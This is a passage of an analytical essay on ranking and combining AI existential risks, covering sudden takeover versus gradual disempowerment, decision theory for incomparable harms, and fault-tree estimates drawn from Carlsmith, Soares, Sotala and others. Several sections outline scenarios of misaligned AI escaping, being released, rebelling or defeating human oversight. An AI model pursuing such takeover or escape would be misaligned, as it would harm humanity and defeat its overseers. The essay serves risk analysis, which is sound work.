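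Published estimates of different risks can be far apart. Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, and warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the nuclear estimate three times too low, the risks would be about 3.3% and 0.3%, a ratio of 11 to 1. The nuclear catastrophe would then have to be more than 11 times as bad for nuclear war to have the higher expected harm. The same errors applied to the working pair would give 3.3–30% for A and about 7–60% for B. Because these ranges overlap, even people who thought the two outcomes equally bad couldn't rank them. Ord's estimates may also be wrong by much more than a factor of three.

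### The unanimity rule

The verdict at 60% relies on a general rule. According to Schoenfield, philosophers use a set of value functions to represent values that lack exact exchange rates. Each function gives every outcome an exact number. One outcome is better than another if every function in the set gives it a higher number. If the functions disagree, neither outcome is better. In the working pair, each admissible x belongs to one such function.

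The unanimity rule extends this from outcomes to gambles. If every function in the set gives one option a higher expected value than the other, we ought to choose that option. Schoenfield states a parallel rule for imprecise probabilities and a combined rule, which applies only when one option has the higher expected value for every pairing of an admissible probability with an admissible value function.

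The combined rule is demanding because it ranks two risks only if every pairing of the allowed values gives the same order. Suppose A has a probability between 8% and 12%, B has a probability between 55% and 65%, and x is at least 0.2. If B is at 55%, x at 0.2 and A at 12%, B's expected loss is 0.11 and A's is 0.12. Other pairings make B the larger risk, so the rule gives no ranking. If x is at least 0.25, B's expected loss is at least about 0.14, which is above A's maximum of 0.12, so the rule ranks B as the larger risk.

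Unanimity doesn't determine what to choose when the functions disagree, so philosophers have proposed various additional rules. Schoenfield found that every decision theory then defended for such values included unanimity, and she wrote her paper to show that they were all wrong.

### Two opaque boxes

Her argument uses a kind of case from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). You have no preference between two items, say a painting and a piano, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes into the left box and which into the right, and you don't see the result. A second toss decides which box gets an extra dollar, and you see it go into the right box. You may take one box.

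| | Painting in the right box | Piano in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | Painting + $1 | Piano + $1 |
| Take the left box | Piano | Painting |

You may clearly take the right box, and under the unanimity rule you must. Each box is equally likely to hold the painting or the piano, so whatever values a value function gives them, the right box's expected value is higher by the value of the dollar. Yet if you could look inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed. It seems odd that you must take the right box now when you know that, with full information, you would be free to take either.

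Catastrophes could have the same structure. Suppose that extinction and a bleak life without control are incomparable, and that one of them has become unavoidable. There are two emergency plans, blue and red. One leads to extinction and the other to the bleak life, and each is equally likely to be the one that leads to extinction. The blue plan also delays its outcome by one good day. Unanimity requires choosing the blue plan, although its outcome is certain not to be better than the red plan's.

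Hare sets out arguments on both sides and leans towards taking the dollar. He proposes prospectism, which permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling in the person's missing preferences. The right box has the higher expected utility on all of them, so prospectism forbids taking the left one.

Schoenfield disagrees. In her version, you want to donate a large sum either to a meals programme for the homeless or to an arts programme at a poor school, and the two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and you could give him a lift. If a value function gives the meals programme m and the arts programme a, and the lift adds r to one and s to the other, then:

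expected value of going east = 0.5(m + r) + 0.5(a + s)

expected value of going west = 0.5m + 0.5a

Going east has the higher expected value on every function, but Schoenfield thinks you are still allowed to go west. Her principle LINK says that if you are certain neither option will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either one. She argues that expected value is only useful as a guide to actual value, and that a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it forbids you to go west when you know that going east will turn out no better. If going west seems wrong, she suggests, that may be because it would reveal a bad character. She also thinks our instinct to take the extra comes from ordinary cases, where the two outcomes might be exactly equal and a small addition would count.

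Bales and colleagues reach the same verdict by a different principle, Competitiveness, which permits an option if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They also criticise Hare's claim that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that nothing is a reason to take the left. Suppose your house has burnt down and a charity offers you two boxes, one holding a voucher for suits and the other a voucher for casual clothes. The right box also holds a dollar. If a coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and the charity has added a free suit to each box. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no free suits. You want the casual voucher together with a suit far more than anything else, and only the left box can give you that combination. But if you list the possible contents one by one, the boxes offer the same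 chances of a suit and of each voucher, and the right one also has the dollar.

The example shows that we can't always value a package by adding up the values of its parts. It is a weaker objection to the unanimity rule, which values whole outcomes. Any value function that gave enough weight to the combination of suit and casual clothes would favour the left box.

Even if Schoenfield and Bales et al. are right about the boxes, the verdict at 60% may still hold. Suppose for simplicity that A and B can't both happen, and that we can prevent only one of them.

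| | A would happen (10%) | B would happen (60%) | Neither would happen (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent A | No catastrophe | Disempowerment | No catastrophe |
| Prevent B | Extinction | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

In 70% of cases, one choice leads to a plainly better outcome than the other. LINK therefore doesn't permit us to ignore the expected values, because we aren't certain that neither choice will do better. Competitiveness doesn't apply either, because each choice does worse than the other in one of the columns. The boxes are a special case because the outcomes are incomparable whichever way the coin lands. Most real risks leave some chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which everyone agrees is better than either harm.

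One could therefore keep unanimity and make an exception for cases like the boxes, but a small change in the odds can remove the exception. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that both boxes hold a painting, the right box might be better than the left. LINK then no longer applies, and the rule requires you to take the dollar. It is hard to believe that such a small chance should decide whether you may leave the dollar.

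### The case for taking the dollar

Newer work has mostly strengthened Hare's side. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the principle of stochastic dominance, according to which one gamble is better than another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. It shouldn't matter which side of the coin brings which outcome. Both boxes give you an even chance of a painting or a piano, and the right box offers a better version of each.

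The first objection to Schoenfield's side is that we may not always have reason to copy the preferences we would have with full information. Imagine one bet that pays an extra dollar on heads and another that pays it on tails. You should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though you know you will prefer one once you have seen the coin. So we can't always adopt in advance an attitude we know we will have later, and someone who wants to adopt a lack of preference in advance has to explain why that attitude is special.

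Their own argument starts with a case where the options are comparable. An apple is better than poison in every way, and so is an orange. If a fair coin will decide whether you get the apple or the poison, you shouldn't care which side gives you the apple, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
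|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison and one of the fruits have swapped places. You don't care about such swaps, so you should be indifferent between gamble 1 and gamble 4. Those two have the same result in state 3 and differ only in that the apple and the orange have swapped places, so you shouldn't care about that swap either, even if apples and oranges are incomparable. The same reasoning applies to the painting and the piano. If swapping them makes no difference, the left box is as good as a box that always holds the same item as the right one but no dollar. The right box is clearly better than that box, so it is also better than the left one.

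The argument depends on transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets us compare two gambles while ignoring any state where they have the same result. Some economists and philosophers reject the sure-thing principle because it conflicts with common attitudes to risk. One could also object that the claim about apples and poison already assumes most of the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the boxes give us a reason for doubt only when outcomes are incomparable, and that someone who rejected the claim about poison would have to give up almost all reasoning from chances. This reply works against anyone who accepts ordinary reasoning from chances, but not against someone who already rejects the sure-thing principle.

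At 60%, neither choice stochastically dominates the other, because preventing B leaves a higher chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, but preventing A leaves a higher chance of avoiding extinction. To rank them, we need the limit on x and the full unanimity rule as well as stochastic dominance.

A related dispute concerns Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. Francis and Gustafsson reject it using the example of a choice between two job offers. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed offer is better in expectation on both counts. You might reasonably prefer the fixed offer to the gamble even if you wouldn't prefer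 it to either of the gamble's outcomes taken alone. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) states the conflict in general terms. If we rank gambles by their expected result on each dimension, and rank outcomes only when one is at least as good on all dimensions, we have to give up Negative Dominance.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use the same principle, Negative Dominance, against incomparability. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a coin decides the lives of two people. In the first lottery, one person always becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides who gets which. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, so it seems better overall. Yet every outcome of one lottery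 seems incomparable with every outcome of the other, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery is not better. We must give up either Negative Dominance, or the idea that better prospects for everyone are better overall, or the incomparability.

Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. That would also mean giving up Schoenfield's position, since LINK implies Negative Dominance in such cases. Every option has drawbacks, because *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents a set of independently plausible constraints that no decision theory for such choices can satisfy together. But the job offer example makes Negative Dominance look like the easiest principle to give up, and without it there is less reason to distrust unanimity.

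### Whether forced choices reveal a ranking

Governments and grantmakers have to choose what to fund whether or not they can compare A with B, and one might infer a hidden ranking, or even a number, from their choices. For example, an interviewer could ask someone whether she would rather remove a 10% risk of extinction or a 1% risk of disempowerment, then raise the second risk until she switches. If she switches at 25%, her choices fit an x of 0.4.

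But people can choose without a preference. Bales and colleagues imagine that your mother is in the path of a flood and your father in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one. Saving one doesn't show that you value the other less. It doesn't show that you value them equally either. If you did, a small benefit, such as free grief counselling for the families of flood victims, would settle whom to save, and it wouldn't. Similarly, the woman who switched at 25% might switch at 40% next week without thinking she had made a mistake either time.

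A stronger objection to incomplete preferences is that someone who has them can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose she owns a painting and has no preference between it and a piano, whether or not the piano comes with a stool. She swaps the painting for the piano, pays ten cents to add the stool, which she wants, and then swaps both for the painting. She has the painting again but is ten cents poorer, although she disliked none of the trades.

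Bales and colleagues suggest that she could avoid this by sticking to a plan or by considering her past choices. Francis and Gustafsson note that such arguments need stronger assumptions when they target incomplete preferences than when they target preferences that run in a circle. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement of Hare's theory meant to resist one version of the trap. Even if none of these defences worked, the trades would show only that she ought to choose as if she had a complete ranking. An agency that fixes x at 0.4 to keep its decisions consistent has adopted an exchange rate, and another agency could be just as consistent with 0.7.

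### Precaution and official assessments

Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should reject policies that have a significant chance of very serious harm. Applying it doesn't seem to require exchange rates, but it doesn't rank A and B, since both may be over the threshold. Vredenburgh also points out that its verdict depends on how many decisions we consider together. If a thousand decisions to deploy AI each added 0.02 percentage points to the probability of B, no single decision would seem risky enough to reject, but together they would add 20 points. Expected risk handles this better because it counts each small increase.

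Official assessments have often treated different kinds of harm separately. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency had about 75 of its managers and experts compare 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and welfare effects such as property damage, and did not combine the rankings. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Indoor radon, for example, is a serious cause of cancer but does little harm to ecosystems, so its overall rank would have depended on how the agency weighed cancer against ecological damage.

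RAND, an American research organisation, covered six hazards in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024): asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. It considered damage to societies and ecosystems as well as deaths. It also said AI could amplify the other hazards, which makes AI partly a risk factor in the sense used here. Anyone ranking all six together would therefore have to decide whether to count a pandemic that AI helped to cause under AI or under pandemics.

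The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and reviews the evidence for each without ranking them. It puts loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, so matters close to A and B fall into different classes. This is weak evidence that A and B are incomparable. The report is meant to summarise the science for policymakers, and it may leave out a ranking because the evidence was too thin or because setting priorities was not part of its task.

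## Several sufficient routes: what the OR gate implies

Someone who can't rank A and B may still want to know how likely at least one of them is to happen, and how much that probability would fall if work on one of them succeeded. The answers depend on how the two routes combine.

### OR gates and AND gates

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top, write the events that could cause it underneath, and connect them with gates. Any one of the events under an OR gate is enough to cause the failure, while an AND gate requires all of them. A hospital loses power only if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail, so those two events go under an AND gate. The generator fails if it has no fuel or if its starter battery is flat, so those go under an OR gate.

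A and B go under an OR gate, and the probability that at least one of them happens is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term prevents double counting. If A happens in 10 of 100 equally likely futures and B in 20, adding the two gives 30, but that counts any future with both A and B twice. If the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one happens wouldn't change the probability of the other, both happen in 10% × 20% = 2% of futures, so at least one happens in 28%.

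If we assume nothing about dependence, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 10 futures. The total therefore lies between 20%, if B happens in every future that has A, and 30%, if A and B never happen together. With any number of routes, the total is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities.

The overlap between the two routes consists of futures in which each would have run to completion if the other hadn't got there first. This includes futures in which A happens first, even though nobody would then be left alive to lose control gradually. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes the same point about survival with the example of a castaway on a desert island. If two companies each send a boat, the castaway leaves on only one, but either would have been enough.

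For an AND gate, we multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The result is never higher than the probability of the least likely event. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls models with AND gates conjunctive and those with OR gates disjunctive, and notes that real disasters can mix the two. The working pair is such a mix, because an OR gate joins A and B, and each route is a chain of steps that must all happen. A requires that someone builds a very capable system, that the system has goals nobody intended, that it escapes or is released, and that the world's defences fail.

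### A single chain or many ways to fail

The best-known AND model of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy. He divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
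| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

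Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them doesn't assume independence. Carlsmith originally estimated about 5%, then raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. His original estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high probabilities for the premises.

The chain describes something close to A, though it allows for many AI systems and a slower escalation. It covers only part of the existential risk from AI. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and he says the product is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

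Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this method gives answers that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain might give each step a probability of about 50%. Six steps then give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the steps are about. Six independent routes under an OR gate, also at 50% each, give 63 in 64, or about 98%.

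Soares gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who used a series of stages to estimate Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. If Trump got through the first stages, that was evidence that he was an effective campaigner, and it should have raised his chances in the later ones. Soares suspects that people seldom raise the later probabilities enough. Carlsmith lists this among the possible biases in his own method, but replies that some claims really do need many things to be true, and that these deserve to be broken into steps. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark eats you.

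The choice of gate explains only part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith also gives a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. Soares assigns the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. Both calculations use an AND gate, so the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their different beliefs about AI. The number of steps has a smaller effect. When Soares assigned probabilities to all six premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop from 77% as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too.

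In a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the AND gate on survival instead. He thinks ruin from misaligned AI is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes because survival needs so much to go right. Some leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and the organisation's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. If survival requires all of these, any one failure is enough for ruin, so ruin has an OR gate.

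He concedes that the items are correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. So the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances of solving each problem, and listing more problems could not push it below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He also accepts that success in one place can make up for failure in another. For example, a good enough technical solution might not need a well-run organisation.

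That second concession matters more for an OR gate. If one success can make up for another failure, many items on the list are risk factors rather than failure routes. A developer that leaks its research makes a race more likely, but the leak doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Carlsmith made a similar objection to an example in Soares's earlier comments, in which survival to 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might also survive with one of the conditions missing. Suppose that survival is certain if all three hold and has a 30% chance otherwise. The chance of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%, which is about double.

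Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses an OR gate for a different purpose and gives no probabilities. He worries that people who discuss only the story in which a superintelligence escapes and takes over will miss other dangers, and that critics will rightly complain that the story depends on too many details. An AI that was exceptionally good at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people might be able to take over without being superintelligent. It might not need to escape either, since its makers could release it because they wanted to make money, were concerned for its rights, or trusted it.

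Sotala sorts such possibilities by how strong an advantage the AI gains, where its abilities come from, how it becomes autonomous and how many AIs there are, then combines them into scenarios. His "classic takeover" and "gradual takeover" resemble A and B. Each scenario still requires several conditions to hold together, so the AND gates remain. He answers the complaint about details by putting several detailed stories under one OR gate, so that if one fails, another could still happen.

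### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues identify four main stories in which humanity survives AI. In technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. In alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. In oversight, some systems have goals that give them reason to destroy us, but people can reliably detect and disable those systems.

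Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention, where a danger gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the four chances of failure, each assuming the earlier stories have failed. The table gives their examples, with a chance of success for each story.

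| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to survival, but the optimist's 99.99% chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's 34.39%. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

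They conclude that the risk of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. If you give the two plateaus together a chance of at most 80%, that leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk under 5%, you must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will save us. They think the difficulties facing both stories make such confidence hard to justify. Oversight, for instance, would have to work for thousands of years, and even small risks add up over that time. But the confidence required depends on the chance given to the plateaus, and someone who gave them 90% would need only 50% confidence that alignment or oversight will save us.

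The problem Soares found in Carlsmith's method also affects this method. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways humanity might ban the research: careful reflection, persuasion by AI systems, and a shocking accident. If the moderate optimist treated these as three separate stories and gave each a 50% chance of succeeding after the previous one had failed, cultural plateau would fail only 12.5% of the time. The risk of destruction would fall from 6.25% to about 1.6% without any new evidence about AI.

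The four stories also protect against some routes better than others. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI governs us but leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives. They also don't separate gradual economic disempowerment from more violent ends. If Duvenaud is right that people could lose control even to AI that does what its operators want, alignment in the ordinary sense might stop A without stopping B. Survival would then require at least one story that blocks A and at least one that blocks B, which a single row of slices couldn't represent.

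### From "each route suffices" to "each route needs its own analysis"

People often take the OR gate as a reason to study every route. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, come close to this. They classify events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans into five categories: unintentional killing, and intentional killing by states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Every such event falls into at least one category, and they call it a tautology that human survival requires preventing all five.

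This is an OR gate, but that doesn't determine how much study each category needs. We need more steps to conclude that the categories should be analyzed separately.

1. If either route runs to completion, the catastrophe happens.
2. So preventing A leaves B's 20%, and preventing B leaves A's 10%.
3. To bring the total below the probability of one route, someone has to make that route less probable.
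4. Making a route less probable requires knowing how it works, and A and B work differently.
5. So each route needs its own analysis.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the bounds on the total, as long as preventing one route doesn't change the other. Even perfect protection against a sudden takeover can't bring the total below 20% if B doesn't change.

Step 4 is less secure, because one measure might block both routes. A worldwide ban on extremely powerful AI would prevent A even if nobody had worked out how such a system would seize control. But we would have to study B to be sure that the ban would prevent it too. If ordinary business software is enough for companies and governments to push people out of decisions, a ban on the most powerful systems might come too late or fail to address the cause. So we need some analysis of each route even to show that one measure blocks both.

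Cappelen and colleagues give step 4 more support, because each of their survival stories calls for different work. If oversight is the best hope, people should build tools that detect and disable dangerous systems. If alignment is the best hope, it may help to treat AI systems well and give them rights, so that they have less reason to fight us. If a ban is the best hope, campaigners should be ready to use accidents to win support for it. If science is going to hit a barrier anyway, avoiding destruction requires very little work.

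The argument also relies on three conditions that the OR gate doesn't guarantee: each route must really be sufficient, it must be probable enough to matter, and people must be able to do something about it.

#### Is each route sufficient?

For A, the doubtful step is usually the last one, from an AI with dangerous goals to human defeat. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post complained that Soares treated this step as nearly certain without listing it. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is far below what is possible. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about the game of Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, and Bensinger called the example a strong hint, not a proof, that AI would have a similar advantage in science and engineering.

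Some of Sotala's scenarios would be terrible but not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill ten million people or more. In one scenario, many AIs rebel early to act before a stronger rival does, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He adds that the turmoil could make a later and worse failure harder to stop. The early rebellion is therefore a risk factor for an existential catastrophe, although it would be sufficient by itself to cause ten million deaths.

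It is less certain that B is sufficient for catastrophe, but Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which life under AI control clearly would be one. Robots first do household chores, then gain legal rights, and by 2030 have taken over most jobs and outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farmland because machines don't need food, and most people eventually starve, although nobody wanted to kill them. The story describes how B could end in extinction but doesn't give a probability. If we use the earlier figure of 5% for the catastrophic versions of B, the total risk under independence falls from 28% to 14.5%.

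#### Is it large enough?

A route can be sufficient and still be too unlikely to deserve attention. Suppose a third route, C, is independent of the others and has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding it under the OR gate raises the total from 28% to 28.0007%, so ignoring C would change almost nothing, even though it is as sufficient as A.

Before we ignore routes below a minimum size, we should group together versions that work in the same way and have the same remedies, because the size of a route depends on how finely we divide it. Suppose someone splits B into 20 versions, according to which industry or branch of government first becomes impossible for humans to steer, and gives each 1% with no overlap. A rule that ignored every route below 2% would then discard all of B, even though its versions add up to 20%.

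#### Can anyone do something about it?

If people couldn't change B's probability, analysing B wouldn't lower the total. It might still help them prepare for the loss or decide how to spend the time before it. But nobody knows how tractable a problem is before looking into it, so intractability is a reason to stop after a serious attempt has failed, and only a weak reason not to try.

### What reducing one route is worth

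We can now ask how much the total falls when one route becomes less likely. Assume that A and B are independent, with probabilities a and b. Avoiding both has a probability of (1 − a) × (1 − b), which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the working pair. If a falls by some amount d, the chance of avoiding both rises by d × (1 − b). So:

value of a cut = size of the cut × probability of surviving the other route

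Preventing A doesn't prevent failure in futures where B happens anyway, so lowering the risk of A from 10% to 5% reduces the total risk by 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 percentage points. Lowering the risk of B from 20% to 15% reduces it by 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 points.

| Change | Total risk | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0 |
| A falls from 10% to 5% | 24% | 4 |
| B falls from 20% to 15% | 23.5% | 4.5 |
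| A disappears | 20% | 8 |
| B disappears | 10% | 18 |
| Both disappear | 0% | 28 |

Cutting the larger route, B, lowers total risk slightly more than cutting A by the same number of percentage points. The difference is much greater if a route can be removed entirely, since removing B lowers total risk by 18 points and removing A lowers it by 8. Removing both lowers it by 28 points, two more than the sum of those reductions, because in 2% of futures both routes would have happened and removing only one would have saved nobody. Reducing one route therefore makes work on the other more valuable. Once B has fallen to 10%, the same five-point cut in A lowers total risk by 4.5 points instead of 4.

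We don't need an exact probability for B to use the formula. If B is somewhere between 5% and 35%, lowering A by five percentage points lowers the total risk by between 3.25 and 4.75 points. The formula does assume that a measure against one route doesn't affect the other, which may be false. For example, Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that restricting access to advanced AI may guard against some dangers while concentrating power.

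The figures so far count every catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose instead that disempowerment has a loss of x, on the earlier scale where extinction is 1, and that people end up extinct in any future where both routes would have happened. The expected loss is then:

a + (1 − a) × b × x

Lowering the probability of A by five percentage points now does some good even in futures where B happens, because people there lose control but stay alive. If x is how bad disempowerment is relative to extinction, the cut in A is worth 0.05 − 0.01x and the same cut in B is worth 0.045x. When x is 1, these are 0.04 and 0.045, as before. When x is 0.5, they are 0.045 and 0.0225, so the cut in A is worth twice as much. The two are equal when x is about 0.91, so if they cost the same, the cut in A is better for anyone who thinks disempowerment is less than 91% as bad as extinction.

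Routes that feed the same OR gate can differ greatly in importance, as an extreme case shows. Suppose one route has a probability of 99% and another, independent of it, has 1%. The chance of avoiding both is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99%. Removing the smaller route raises that chance to 1%, a gain of one hundredth of a percentage point. If the smaller route were the only danger, removing it would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain a hundred times as large. With both routes present, lowering the larger one from 99% to 98% would double the chance of survival to 1.98%. So although either route is sufficient for catastrophe, the smaller one is hardly worth working on until the larger one has been greatly reduced.

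People who are very pessimistic about one route should expect to achieve less by working on others. Suppose misuse of AI carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe. If the chance of ruin from misaligned AI is 90%, which is close to Soares's view, removing the misuse risk would add half a percentage point to the chance of survival. If the chance of ruin from misaligned AI is 5%, as Carlsmith originally estimated, removing the misuse risk would add 4.75 points. Soares and Carlsmith could therefore agree about the size of the misuse risk and still disagree about whether to work on reducing it.

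### Whether listing routes inflates the total

The total probability for an OR gate rises as the list of routes grows, so a sceptic may suspect that a high total mostly reflects the length of the list. Part of this worry is that adding the routes' probabilities counts overlaps more than once. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but the probability that at least one happens is about 40% if they are independent, and only 5% if they always happen together. Subtracting the overlaps fixes this mistake, provided that we know how large they are.

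The other part is psychological. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that people judge an event more probable when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave averages of 22%, 18% and 33%. These add up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes". Tversky and Koehler call splitting an event in this way "unpacking".

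Tversky and Koehler asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The averages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Because the digits were random, people couldn't take them as a hint about which numbers were common, as they might with a researcher's list of causes.

This is a problem for anyone who estimates AI risk by listing routes. A person who gives 15% to "an AI catastrophe" might give 10% to a sudden takeover, 10% to gradual loss of control and 5% to everything else, without having learned anything new. Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Tversky and Koehler found that an event seems less probable when somebody spells out the alternatives to it. So listing ways humanity might survive could make catastrophe seem less likely.

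Defenders of long lists can reply that a short list leaves things out. Someone who thinks only about a superintelligence escaping from a laboratory may never consider an AI that its owners release on purpose, and so their estimate will be too low. The death experiment supports this reply. More than 90% of deaths in the United States are from natural causes, so the 73% that people reached by unpacking was much closer to the truth than 58%. But that doesn't show that unpacking usually improves estimates. People can check guesses about causes of death against records, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

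Adding steps to a route lowers the estimate and adding routes raises it, so the shape of a fault tree can decide the answer when the person filling it in has no firm views. Suppose someone gives 50% to every step and treats all the routes as independent. Two routes with three steps each produce a total of 23%. With six steps each, the total is 3%. Ten routes with three steps each produce 74%. An estimate that changes this much when the forecaster redraws the tree mostly reflects the tree's shape, not her knowledge of the risk.

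Carlsmith tried to guard against such effects by restating his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe. He got about a 95% chance of avoiding it, which agrees with his original 5% chance of catastrophe. Soares didn't find this reassuring, because in the restated version people are safe if any one of several things is true, which is logically equivalent to the original AND gate for catastrophe. Soares recommends also writing out everything that survival requires, as a separate chain, and trying to reconcile the two.

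Another check is to estimate the total before making the list. Suppose a forecaster starts with 25% for any AI catastrophe. She then gives 10% to A, 20% to B and 8% to all other routes together, which comes to about 34% if they are independent. If the list includes a route she had not considered, she has a reason to raise the 25%. If it contains nothing new, unpacking may have inflated the separate figures, and she should look for one to lower. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies, so it may also help to estimate how many of 100 possible futures would include each route.

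## When the routes are connected

The OR gate joining A and B doesn't show whether B is more likely in a world heading for A. A house can flood through a burst pipe or a leaking roof. Both are more likely in a house that nobody has maintained for thirty years, but the diagram is the same as for a well-kept house.

The total of 28% for the working pair was calculated as if the routes were independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to overlook dependence between events. Accounting for dependence changes the pair's total only a little, but it can change which measure is best.

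### A common cause

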